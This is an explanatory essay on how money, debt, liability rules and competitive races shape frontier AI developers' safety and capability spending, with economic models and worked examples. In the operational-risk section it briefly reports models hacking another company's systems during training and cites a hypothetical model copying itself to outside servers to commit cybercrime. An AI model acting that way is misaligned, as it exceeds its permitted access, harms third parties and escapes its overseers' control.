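# How financial resources affect safety-relevant risk-taking by AI developers

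## Financial slack, capability spending and deployment risk

Financial slack is the money and borrowing capacity an organisation has beyond what its present operations need. Management researchers have argued for decades about whether more of it makes companies bolder or more careful. The same question applies to companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer with new money can respond in three ways, and may well do all three at once. It can buy computing power and hire researchers to make its systems more capable. It can spend more on keeping those systems from doing harm. It can also worry less about mistakes, because it could now survive one, and release systems less cautiously.

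Developers' own statements do not show how they divide new funding between safety and other uses. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, raised money in 2026, it said the money would go toward safety research, more computing power and wider product offerings, according to an announcement published by GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund that helped lead the round. That list fits almost any division of the money. The division matters because outsiders can use it to judge when to worry. A funding boom is a warning sign if spare money makes developers careless, but if shortage makes them careless, the dangerous time comes when funding dries up.

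### What counts as slack

The usual definition goes back to the management scholar L. J. Bourgeois, who in 1981 described slack as a cushion of actual or potential resources that lets an organisation adapt to pressure and try new strategies. Suzuki (2015), in *Organizational slack, search antecedents, and R&D*, a review of the field, distinguishes three kinds:

- **Absorbed slack** is spare resource already built into the organisation, such as excess stock, idle machine capacity or more support staff than the work requires.
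- **Unabsorbed slack** is cash and securities that managers can redirect at once. Researchers often measure it as liquid assets in excess of short-term debts.
- **Potential slack** is unused capacity to borrow. One common indicator is the ratio of debt to equity, which *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship* gives as its example.

Different kinds of slack may affect safety differently. A developer can spend spare cash on chips as easily as on testers. Spare hours on a safety team have fewer uses, but they allow the team to deal with an unexpected problem before a launch without new funding.

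A financial constraint is a shortage of cash or credit that stops an organisation from spending as much as it otherwise would. A developer with billions in the bank is therefore still constrained if the data centres it wants cost hundreds of billions and nobody will lend it the difference.

Financial slack is different from profit, and a company can report an enormous loss while having plenty of slack. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* (2026), Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026 and had just recorded a six-month net loss of $80.7 billion. Most of that loss was an accounting adjustment to the value of its financing agreements; the operating loss was $693 million. A profitable company can also have little slack if it has promised all its income to suppliers and lenders.

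Revenue and size are also poor guides to financial slack, since a large business may have nothing to spare and a small one may have just closed a funding round. Even cash can mislead when a company has large spending commitments. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a tally of up to $807 billion in Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade, some of them conditional. Given commitments of that size, much less of the company's cash looks free for other uses. On potential slack, the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the company's bond rating at BB+, one notch below investment grade, so it can borrow, but not on the best terms.

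Race position, meaning how far a developer is ahead of or behind its rivals, is also distinct from financial resources. In the third quarter of 2026, by thezvi's account, Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI while still holding most of the money it had ever raised. A rich developer that is falling behind faces different temptations from a poor one that is ahead, so a study that does not separate money from race position cannot show which one affects risk-taking.

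### What the money might change

Capability investment is spending on chips, data, research and staff meant to make AI systems more able. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times its 2025 figure, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Not all of that is capability investment, because OpenAI uses some of the chips to answer customers' requests, so Epoch AI's breakdowns of companies' spending separate research computing from other computing. The boundary between research and customer use also moves. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of how a developer should divide its chips, notes that Anthropic describes its computing power as a single pool that it can direct to either use.

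Deployment risk is the expected harm from using a given system, inside or outside the developer, under given safeguards. The clearest example is a released model that a customer could use to carry out a cyberattack or design a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors of this risk and pointed to the guardrails and restricted-access programmes it uses against it. Two developers could release equally capable models but take very different deployment risks if only one screens its users.

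Operational risk, the chance of harm from how an organisation runs its activities, is broader and can arise without any release. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a legal and economic analysis of insurance for AI developers, describes a hypothetical model that, while still in testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits cybercrimes. Part of this scenario has since occurred. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, 2026).

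Operational risk is also distinct from the risk of losing money. The older management literature often counts research and development as risk-taking because its payoff is uncertain, and the studies that Suzuki reviews do so. In an AI developer, the same spending would be capability investment. A finding that slack increases "risk-taking" in this sense may therefore provide no evidence about whether managers became less careful with other people's safety.

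Safety spending is the money, computing power and staff time that go into reducing the harm a system may do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposed that developers track how they allocate their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan notes that this estimate relies on best-effort labels, and that legitimate safety research can also advance capability. Safety and capability research are hard enough to separate that *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) devotes a supplement to where to draw the line. Even a well-labelled spending figure measures only inputs and does not show that anything became safer.

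### Activity level and care level

More money can change both how much risky activity a company engages in and how careful it is. The economist Steven Shavell built a theory of accident law on this distinction. In his standard example, driving, the activity level is the number of miles someone drives, and the care level is the precautions they take on each mile, such as keeping to a moderate speed. Even a driver who takes every reasonable precaution poses some danger to pedestrians, so more miles mean more expected accidents.

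Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed why the law can give people a reason to be careful without giving them a reason to limit how often they engage in a risky activity. Under a negligence rule, drivers pay for an accident only if they were careless. Careful drivers therefore have no reason to consider the danger to others when they decide whether to make a trip, and they drive too much. Under strict liability, drivers pay for any harm they cause, careful or not, so they have a reason to drive less as well as more carefully. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, expresses expected harm as the number of times someone engages in the activity multiplied by the expected harm each time.

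For a model release, the activity level is the number of uses, and the care level is the protection around each use, such as request filters, monitoring and access limits. A developer that opens its model to ten times as many people with the same filters raises the activity level without changing the care level. An auditor who looked only at the filters would miss this increase.

The comparison with driving fails in two ways. First, a car changes little from year to year, but a developer keeps replacing its model with a more capable one, so the harm from a single misuse can grow even if the safeguards stay the same. Second, some of the danger may not depend on the number of uses. Gan's model divides the hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet, into a part that builds up with every month spent at a given capability and a part that comes with each gain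 in capability, on the assumption that training a stronger model is dangerous in itself. If the second part is large, spending on capability adds danger even before the model is deployed. Gan assumes an even split between the two parts for the baseline calculation rather than estimating it from data.

### Four answers

**Slack loosens discipline.** Managers with spare resources don't have to justify each choice, and failure threatens them less. *Organizational Slack and Risk‐taking Behaviour* reports some support for this: firms whose slack had grown before they launched a new product were more likely to choose a riskier pricing strategy. But risky pricing endangers the firm's own revenue, not anyone's safety. Loose discipline also doesn't necessarily make managers bolder. Some scholars whom Suzuki reviews expect managers with slack to shirk and build empires while avoiding risky research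 altogether. In an AI developer, the equivalent might be lax testing rather than a reckless launch.

**Slack pays for equipment and research.** On this view, money changes what a developer builds but not how cautious it is. Research benefits from steady funding, and spare money lets a company keep a programme going through a bad year. Suzuki doubts that managers spend more on research just because they have the money, and argues that slack changes which of their existing motives get attention. One consequence would be that well-funded companies respond less to their rivals' research. That would matter for AI, where much of the worry is about racing, but I would not rely on it. It is a theoretical proposition, and Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) noted that Anthropic launched its Opus 5.5 model soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, even though Anthropic's chief executive had called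 for slower releases.

**Financial slack pays for precautions.** Trout expects developers to do too little safety research because it has large upfront costs and rivals can benefit from the results without paying for them. A richer developer can carry those costs more easily and spread them over more uses. It can also afford to wait. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express. The delay is consistent with slack paying for precautions, but Anthropic markets itself on safety and had reason to impress investors, and nobody knows what a poorer developer would have done with the same model.

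**Shortage causes corner-cutting.** A company short of money may skip a test or launch early because it needs the income. *Toward a Model of Risk in Declining Organizations* describes a trap in which decline and the loss of certain kinds of slack lead firms to take more risk, the risks turn out badly, and the firms shrink further. These risks were again unprofitable gambles rather than accidents. Trout's reasons bear more directly on safety. Financial distress can distort a firm's choices about precautions, and a firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause has less reason to prevent it.

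Most of these answers are compatible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model handles 100 million requests a day and one in ten million leads to serious harm, which makes ten harmful cases a day. The developer then raises money, buys enough chips to handle 500 million requests a day, and pays for better filters that cut the rate to one in twenty million. Each request is now half as likely to cause serious harm, but there are 25 harmful cases a day, even though the developer's discipline never slipped. Whether the funding appears to have improved safety therefore depends on whether one measures the rate of harm or the number of cases.

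Looser discipline and better precautions conflict directly, because they predict opposite changes in care per use, but both could be right at different levels of wealth. Several researchers have proposed that research spending rises and then falls as slack grows, though Suzuki complains that they explain neither why this happens nor where spending peaks. For safety-relevant risk-taking, the opposite pattern is at least as plausible. Risk may fall and then rise as slack grows, because desperate companies cut corners and complacent ones stop checking, while companies with moderate slack take the most care. A study that covered only one end of that range would find a clear effect that doesn't hold across the whole range.

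AI developers provide little data for testing how finances affect risk-taking. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, and their financial records are short. Anthropic's annual revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), but its models and competition changed over the same years, so the effect of income is hard to isolate. Serious accidents are also too rare to analyze statistically. Trout observes that frontier AI has not yet produced frequent disasters, and treats catastrophes as uncertain future risks. Most of the evidence therefore comes from older industries. Airlines have decades of accounts and accident reports, and studies of manufacturers can follow many companies through good years and bad. Such records can show how managers respond when they have more or less money. They are a much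 weaker guide to the size of the effect in AI, where the product becomes more powerful as the company spends.

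## Why more money could raise or lower risk-taking

Evidence on how money affected risk-taking by airlines or manufacturers is a guide to AI developers only if money affects both for the same reason. Organisation theorists have mostly tried to explain the effect by what managers focus on, and economists by who bears the loss when something goes wrong. Both fields have some theories in which more money makes firms take more risks and others in which it makes them more careful.

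### What managers pay attention to

The behavioural theory of the firm comes from a 1963 book by Richard Cyert and James March. They described a company as a coalition of managers, workers, investors and others, who each need some reward to stay. Suzuki quotes them as defining slack as what remains after those rewards.

Cyert and March thought that managers look for alternatives when results fall short of an aspiration level, and rarely look for the best possible course of action. An aspiration level is a performance target, usually taken from past results or from rivals. This "problemistic search" starts close to the problem and to what the firm already does. A developer whose model sold badly might first cut the price, then hurry the next release, and rethink its strategy only if both failed. A poor organisation that keeps missing its target therefore moves further from familiar ground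 and probably takes more risk, while a rich one that meets its target has no such reason to change.

Rich organisations also search, but they do so because plentiful money lets departments start projects they like that would never survive a tight budget. This is called slack search. The theory predicts that a rich developer will run more experiments, but not which kind. A team with spare chips might train a more dangerous model, or it might spend a year working out how the current one reaches its answers.

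Slack also protects a firm from the effects of bad news. *The silence of the slacked* (2025) argues that this protection can make managers less likely to notice outside signals they should heed. A developer with years of cash might ignore customer complaints or a near miss that would prompt a poorer one to act.

A developer can be rich and still miss its targets. If its managers judge themselves against a rival that is ahead, they have both a problem to solve and the money to try something drastic.

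March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, compared how decision theorists define risk with how executives think about it. They found that executives distinguished sharply between gambling and taking risks, which they saw as part of the job. Executives were also quite insensitive to probability estimates, and were influenced more by which critical performance target had their attention. Managers may therefore treat a 1% chance of disaster much like a 0.1% chance, which is a problem for any theory that assumes developers weigh one against the other.

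In March and Shapira's 1992 model, managers focus on either an aspiration level or a survival point, where resources run out and the organisation ceases to exist. Managers who focus on the aspiration level take more risk the further they fall below it, become cautious once they are just above it, and take more risk again when they are far above it. Managers who focus on the survival point grow more cautious as it gets closer. *Aspirations or survival* (Ross, 2021) tested the model in four randomised studies. In the first, people who focused on an aspiration level chose the risky option more often when they were below it than when they were above it, which supports the model's claim about aspiration levels.

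In the model, a poor firm may take more or less risk, depending on what its board worries about. With a year of cash left, a board worried about bankruptcy would postpone a launch that might bring a ruinous lawsuit, while a board worried about OpenAI's lead would bring the same launch forward. The prediction is clearer for a rich firm, because being far from its survival point and comfortably above its target both allow more risk.

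Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981 that threats make organisations rigid. Under threat, people take in less information, senior managers make more of the decisions themselves, and everyone falls back on well-practised routines. This works well against a familiar threat but badly when conditions have changed. So we would expect a poor organisation, which feels more threatened, to try fewer new things than a rich one.

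A rigid developer can still be unsafe, though. A frightened developer might drop its most adventurous research but keep running last year's tests on a model for which they are no longer adequate, while its safety team finds it harder to reach decision-makers. By the usual measures in management research, this developer now takes less risk, but its deployment risk has increased.

### Whose money is at stake

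The people who run a firm are often spending someone else's money. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) examines the resulting conflict over free cash flow, the cash left after a firm has funded every project expected to earn more than its capital costs. Shareholders want that cash returned, but managers often prefer to keep it and spend it on projects that lose money, because a larger firm brings them more power and pay. Jensen argues that debt helps because a firm can't spend the money it owes in interest on growth. On this theory, rich firms expand too much, while poor or indebted firms have to choose their projects carefully.

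Jensen was writing about established companies with more income than good uses for it. Later research on free cash flow has largely been about payouts, the cash that companies return to shareholders, and *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* notes that established firms dominate the public stock markets by value. Alphabet, Google's parent, fits Jensen's description better than Anthropic, which has been raising money to buy more chips. The theory is also mainly about how much a firm does. Careless growth would increase a developer's activity, but the theory doesn't imply that the developer would take fewer precautions for each use, and some of the wasted money might even go to a larger safety department than the firm needs.

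Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, studied the costs that arise when a firm takes on debt or outside shareholders. One of these is risk-shifting, in which owners take gambles whose losses fall mostly on lenders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company owes $10 billion and has assets worth $10 billion, so the owners' stake is worth nothing. It can take a gamble that is equally likely to gain $6 billion or lose $8 billion, which on average loses $1 billion. The owners keep the $6 billion if the gamble succeeds, but the lenders bear the loss if it fails, getting back only $2 billion of their $10 billion. The owners expect to gain $3 billion and the lenders expect to lose $4 billion, so the owners take the gamble. If the company had $30 billion of assets and the same debt, the owners would bear the whole $8 billion loss and would turn the gamble down.

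The effect of more money on risk-taking depends partly on where the money comes from. Raising $20 billion by selling shares gives a developer's owners more to lose, while borrowing it may give them a reason to take bigger risks with it. Lenders can anticipate this and charge more interest or write limits into the contract, but the people an AI system might harm have not negotiated any such protection.

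### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses injurers who have too few assets to pay for the accidents they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because they can lose no more than $30,000 either way.

In his model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident at that level of care, *L* is the harm and *y* is the injurer's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral injurer with assets below *L* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, and so undervalues each precaution. An injurer with very few assets takes no care, but above a certain threshold, care rises with assets.

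Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $0.5 billion precaution would eliminate that risk. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the precaution is worth buying overall. A firm with only $10 billion at stake has an expected loss of $0.1 billion without the precaution, so it doesn't buy it. A firm with $150 billion at stake would have to pay for all of the harm, so its expected loss is $1 billion and it buys the precaution.

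A firm starts buying the precaution when it has $50 billion to lose, because 1% of that equals the precaution's price. A firm that grows from $10 billion to $40 billion still declines to buy it, and one that grows from $150 billion to $300 billion would have bought it anyway. A researcher who studied either firm would conclude that money has no effect on safety.

If the harm were $10 trillion instead, the expected harm would be $100 billion, and any precaution that removed it for less than that would be worth buying. The richer firm, with $150 billion, would now be judgment-proof as well, because it could pay for only 1.5% of the damage and so would expect to lose only $1.5 billion. It would still buy the precaution at $0.5 billion but would refuse it at $2 billion, although the benefit would be fifty times the cost.

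Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability altogether. For example, a $500 million precaution might cut the chance of the $100 billion harm only from 1% to 0.2%. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the firm an expected 0.8% of its assets, so a firm needs $62.5 billion before it will pay for it. Under negligence, a careful firm saves the full 1%, so $50 billion is enough. The negligence rule works only if a court knows what proper care was, which is hard with a technology that changes every few months.

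Having few assets also distorts a firm's decision about whether to do something risky at all. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility that decides to build a nuclear plant, which could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility has only $100 million in assets to lose. Similarly, an AI developer with few assets might train or release a model that a firm with more to lose would not.

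In the 1986 model, care takes effort but leaves the injurer's assets untouched. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) examines precautions that cost money. It finds that an injurer who might go bankrupt may take too little care or too much, and that care need not rise with wealth. If an accident bankrupts a firm, any money it had not spent on precautions goes to the victims. When such an accident is 40% likely, a dollar of precautions costs the owners only 60 cents on average, because after an accident they would have lost the dollar anyway. This discount can lead a poorer firm to take more care than a richer one.

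This discount hardly matters for catastrophes, because at a 1% risk it is only one cent per dollar. Trout points out that it also applies only to precautions that make an accident less likely, not those that limit the damage.

A more important correction is that owners who lose their firm also lose the profits it would have made. Trout draws on work by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who distinguish firms that are likely to fail because of the cost of an accident from those likely to fail because of poor earnings. When accidents are the main threat, even a firm with few assets may take more care than a fully solvent one, to protect its future profits. When poor earnings are the main threat, every dollar spent on precautions makes bankruptcy more likely, and firms take less care than judgment-proofness alone would predict. In the illustration, the firm with $10 billion would buy the $0.5 billion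 precaution if its owners also expected $90 billion of future profit and believed that an accident was the most likely way to lose it.

### How far this applies to AI companies

In a December 2025 analysis, Trout examines which of these distortions affect frontier AI, and he recommends compulsory insurance. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that offers insurance for AI products, but the company didn't fund the research.

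Trout had earlier argued that the industry's main distortion was judgment-proofness, meaning that developers could not pay the damages they might owe, and he was surprised to change his mind. He asked whether a sudden liability of $20 billion would bankrupt each developer. He thought this extremely unlikely for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, whose net assets he put in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but entirely plausible for start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to call, because the answer depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster or abandon the company.

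Some of those judgments are now out of date. By mid-2026 Anthropic's cash was more than five times Trout's threshold, though the company had promised much of that money to suppliers.

The $20 billion threshold is a bigger problem. Trout chose it because it is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, and he wanted to know what insurance could fix. It isn't an estimate of how much harm an AI system could do, and hardly any developer could pay more than a fraction of a $10 trillion loss. His finding that judgment-proofness matters little for the largest developers therefore applies only to losses small enough to insure, which leaves out the catastrophes that people worry about most.

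His second argument doesn't depend on the threshold. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. This is an intuition rather than evidence, but it fits his view that competition matters more. Developers have good commercial reasons to fix frequent failures such as invented facts, since customers notice them and the firm that solves the problem wins business, but preventing a rare catastrophe doesn't win market share. If he is right, developers will spend new money on reliability and capability long before they spend it on preventing catastrophes.

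Trout also expects the fear of going out of business to make the start-ups less careful. When he wrote, most of them were losing money quickly, and one that grew too slowly could lose its investors and face closure or a forced sale. To its managers, falling behind is a much more vivid threat to the company's survival than a liability claim that may never come. On this theory, a large funding round should relieve the pressure and make the developer more careful. The relief may not last if the developer then signs contracts for computing power that it can only honour by growing faster.

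By contrast, managers have less reason to prevent a disaster if they expect a government bailout, whether the government would rescue the firm or pay for emergency services and help the victims. Trout thinks this effect requires a disaster big enough to force the government to act and an industry important enough to save. He considers the first condition met and the second increasingly so. Growth can therefore make a firm less careful by making it indispensable. Trout is unsure how strong the effect is. His brief look at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggested that the government had given away little, and an AI disaster could just as well lead to a regulatory crackdown.

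People who start technology companies tend to be unusually optimistic and tolerant of risk, and venture capitalists push them further that way because they need a few enormous successes to pay for many failures. Trout adds a version of the winner's curse. The winning bidder in an auction tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize, and similarly, the developer most willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. If investors favour bold founders, well-funded developers will take more risks than others even if the money itself has no effect, which complicates any study of money and risk.

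### The case for compulsory insurance

A firm that can't pay for the harm it might do has little reason to insure against it. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for full cover would go toward $70,000 in damages that the injurer could never have been made to pay. Trout therefore wants the law to require insurance. Premiums turn a distant and uncertain loss into a regular bill, and an insurer can also inspect the firm, require particular safeguards and fund safety research that each competing developer would rather leave to others.

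The alternative is to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, which Shavell (2005) compared with compulsory insurance. Trout doubts that an asset requirement would help struggling firms. If a firm must close when its assets fall below the minimum, raising the minimum puts more firms close to closing, and cash that a developer must hold by law doesn't count as slack.

Under Trout's plan, only the few developers at the frontier would have to insure, and only against named catastrophes. Each would need about $2 billion or more of cover, and none could get it from a subsidiary that insures only its parent. He expects that ordinary insurers would refuse such a large and unfamiliar risk, so the developers would have to set up a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't, the government could force insurance companies to cover them jointly. American nuclear operators set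 up a similar mutual after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It insures only members of an industry safety institute and uses the institute's inspections in setting premiums. But as Trout concedes, the operators already had liability insurance when the accident happened, so insurance alone doesn't guarantee safety.

Trout answers three objections. First, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that insurers can't tell how risky a particular AI company is. Trout replies that insurers can still refuse cover to firms without certain protections, and can set prices by visible things such as the size of the business. The second objection is that insurers would lobby to limit liability. Trout points out that lawyers for injured people lobby too, and that a study of American liability reforms found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. The third is that private oversight would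 displace government regulation. Trout thinks the two can support each other, as when American car insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags.

Trout's reply on pricing concedes a lot. Premiums that depend on the size of the business may discourage a developer from doing too much, but they don't reward it for taking care. In Shavell's model, injurers who must buy full cover from insurers who can't observe their precautions take no care at all. This problem would be smaller under Trout's plan, because a $2 billion policy would leave a rich company to pay most of a large claim itself, but the plan still depends heavily on inspection.

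Trout's job gives him an interest in more insurance, but not all his conclusions serve that interest. He sees little justification for requiring developers to insure against small and medium-sized product failures, the only ones AI insurance start-ups had covered so far.

### Telling the theories apart

Several of these theories make the same prediction, so a simple correlation between cash and risk-taking can't show which of them is right. For each theory, the table lists the predicted effect of more money on a developer's risk-taking and an observation that would support the theory.

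| Theory | Effect of more money | Observation that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Slack search | More experiments, dangerous or protective | Teams start projects that no rival, customer or setback prompted |
| Problemistic search | Less risk, if the money comes with meeting the target | Risk rises after a missed target, even at developers with plenty of cash |
| Shifting attention | More risk at rich developers; either direction at poor ones | Equally poor developers act differently depending on whether managers worry about rivals or bankruptcy |
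| Threat rigidity | More willingness to try new things | Under threat, fewer people make decisions and old tests stay in use |
| Free cash flow | More wasteful growth | Spending follows cash even when good projects are scarce, and falls when interest payments take the cash |
| Risk-shifting | Less risk if owners supply the money, possibly more if lenders do | Equal sums have different effects depending on their source |
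| Judgment-proofness | More care, until assets cover the possible harm | Care improves only against harms larger than the developer's previous assets |
| Beard's cheaper precautions | Sometimes less care | Poor developers spend heavily on preventing likely accidents, but not on limiting damage |
| Survival motive | More care if poor earnings were the main threat | Precautions improve when funding ends a cash shortage, but not when a secure developer gets richer |
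| Expected bailout | Less care, if growth makes the developer indispensable | Care falls when a government signals support, with cash unchanged |
| Overconfident founders | None; bold founders attract the money | Risky habits are there before the funding and stay the same after it |

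## Models of AI developers dividing resources between speed and safety

Theories about slack, debt and liability mostly deal with one firm at a time. But AI developers compete, so new money also changes what a developer expects from its rivals. Economists study this with race models, in which they specify each developer's goals and options and then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would change if the others kept theirs.

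Much of this work builds on *Racing to the precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In its model, several teams try to be first to build a powerful AI, precautions slow a team down, and only the winner's precautions determine whether there is a catastrophe. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, describes the 2016 paper as mainly concerned with how the teams' knowledge of their own strength and position affects their safety choices. The model does not include money. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, noted that this model and several successors took each team's capability as given by nature, whereas real developers have to buy theirs.

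### Dividing a limited budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides a limited amount of resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first. Spending on safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe, but delays AGI's arrival.

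If more firms divide the same total resources, they spend a larger fraction on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Each firm might prefer a slower, safer race but can't bring one about by slowing down alone. A firm that could convincingly commit to caution would do better, because its rivals would slow down in response.

In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when fewer than a critical number of them are competing. With more firms than that, AGI is so dangerous that achieving it has a negative expected value, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

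Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on how dangerous AGI is depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can lower the risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because each firm can spend more on both safety and capability, but they raise the risk when there are more. A funding boom could therefore make AGI safer if investors backed a few existing developers, and more dangerous if they created many new ones.

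Extra funding could make AGI safer but still increase the near-term risk of catastrophe, because AGI could arrive sooner. For example, if funding raises the chance of AGI within five years from 30% to 60% and lowers the chance that it ends in catastrophe from 27% to 17%, the chance of a catastrophe within five years rises from about 8% to about 10%.

### A worked example

The following race illustrates how such models work, though it is much simpler than the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Each of *N* equal firms divides a budget *R* between speed *x* and safety *y*. A firm's chance of winning is its speed divided by the total speed of all firms. The probability that the winner causes a catastrophe is exp(−*y*), so each extra unit of safety spending removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless there is a catastrophe, in which case every firm loses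 1.

Suppose one firm moves a little money from safety to speed. For each unit it moves, its chance of winning rises by (*N*−1)/(*N*²*x*), and winning instead of a rival is worth 1 − exp(−*y*), the prize times the chance of a safe outcome. But the firm already had a 1/*N* chance of winning, and if it does win, the risk of catastrophe is now higher by exp(−*y*) per unit moved. A catastrophe costs the winner 2, because it loses the prize as well as suffering the harm. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which simplifies to

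((*N*−1)/*N*)(exp(*y*) − 1) = 2(*R* − *y*).

| Firms | Budget of each | Speed | Safety | Share of budget on speed | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.68 | 1.32 | 34% | 27% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.22 | 1.78 | 41% | 17% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 45% | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 38% | 54% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 34% | 77% |

When two firms' budgets rise from 2 to 3, both speed and safety go up, and the risk falls from 27% to 17%. But the share of the budget spent on speed rises from 34% to 41%, so an outsider who watched only the share spent on safety would wrongly conclude that the race had become more dangerous.

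Ten firms that each have a budget of 2 run a 33% risk, because each has more rivals to beat. If the ten had to split the two firms' original combined budget of 4, the risk would be 77%, even though they would spend the same share of it on speed as the two firms did. The risk is higher because each firm would have to pay for its own safety work out of a tiny budget.

With ten firms and budgets of 1, the winner has a 46% chance of getting the prize and a 54% chance of causing a catastrophe, so winning is worth −0.08 on average. A firm in this race expects to lose 0.49 overall, but it stays in because the other nine would carry on without it, and it would then expect to lose 0.54. This is the behaviour Dziuda describes.

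The example can't reproduce the change of sign because a larger *R* always means a larger *y* in its equation, so more money lowers the risk however many firms there are. The change must come from something the example leaves out, and the most important omission is time. Without arrival dates, a firm can't gain by bringing a profitable AGI forward or lose by hastening a disastrous one. The example also assumes that firms are equal, choose once and can't react to each other, and that safety work costs the same however capable the system is.

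Whether more rivals make a race more dangerous depends on the model's assumptions. In the model that Polborn published alone in 2025, safety costs no money. Developers choose how tightly to restrict a technology, looser restrictions make it more powerful, and the least restricted version sets the risk for everyone. The race is most dangerous with two developers, provided the prize is small relative to the catastrophe. A small advantage often decides a contest between two developers but rarely one among ten, while the developer that takes the risk still faces the danger. Adding developers also doesn't reduce what each can spend on safety, whereas it does when they share a fixed pool of resources.

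### When developers can buy more compute

A developer with willing investors doesn't have a fixed budget. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, developers choose how much compute, or computing power, to buy at the going price, and how to divide it between performance and safety. Performance is

*p* = *B* × (compute for performance)^β

and safety, measured as the odds against the developer causing a disaster, is

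*s* = *A* × (compute for safety)^α × *p*^(−θ).

Here *A* and *B* are constants, and the exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The third exponent, θ, measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as it becomes more capable.

Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies *s* by 2^(α−θβ). If α, β and θ are all 0.5, the odds against a disaster rise by 19%. If θ is 1.5 instead, they fall by 16%. For identical developers, cheaper compute therefore makes the race safer when θ is below α/β (1 in this case) and more dangerous when θ is above it.

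The worked example is just as sensitive to the formula for the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is exp(−*y*/*x*) instead of exp(−*y*), a faster developer needs proportionally more safety work to keep the same risk. Doubling every budget then doubles both speed and safety and leaves the risk unchanged.

There is little evidence about which case holds in practice. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models scaled similarly with size. But a model that reliably avoids harmful answers is very different from a system that could cause a disaster, so the finding is weak evidence about θ for frontier systems.

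Their model also implies that extra cash alone would not change a developer's behaviour. Developers never run out of money, and they buy compute until another unit is no longer worth its price. A developer given $10 billion would therefore save the money and buy as much compute as before, though cheaper chips would change its behaviour. In a model with a fixed budget, by contrast, firms put all their extra money into speed or safety. Whether financial slack matters in a race thus depends partly on whether developers are financially constrained. Money could also matter by giving a developer more to lose, but the gift in this example doesn't change the cost of a disaster.

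The effect of financial help also depends on who gets it. If one developer gets a subsidy so large that its rivals can't compete, it can shift its focus from performance to safety, and the chance of disaster falls towards zero. This result assumes that the prize is fixed, since a developer that valued better AI for its own sake would keep working on performance. A smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely, because it may increase spending on performance without ending the competition.

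Subsidising the more careful developer isn't reliably safer either. Its rival may cut back on safety to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to compensate. When only the winner can cause a disaster, the subsidy does help if the rival believes that safety is trivially easy. Jensen and colleagues reached these conclusions by solving the model for many parameter values and did not prove them in general.

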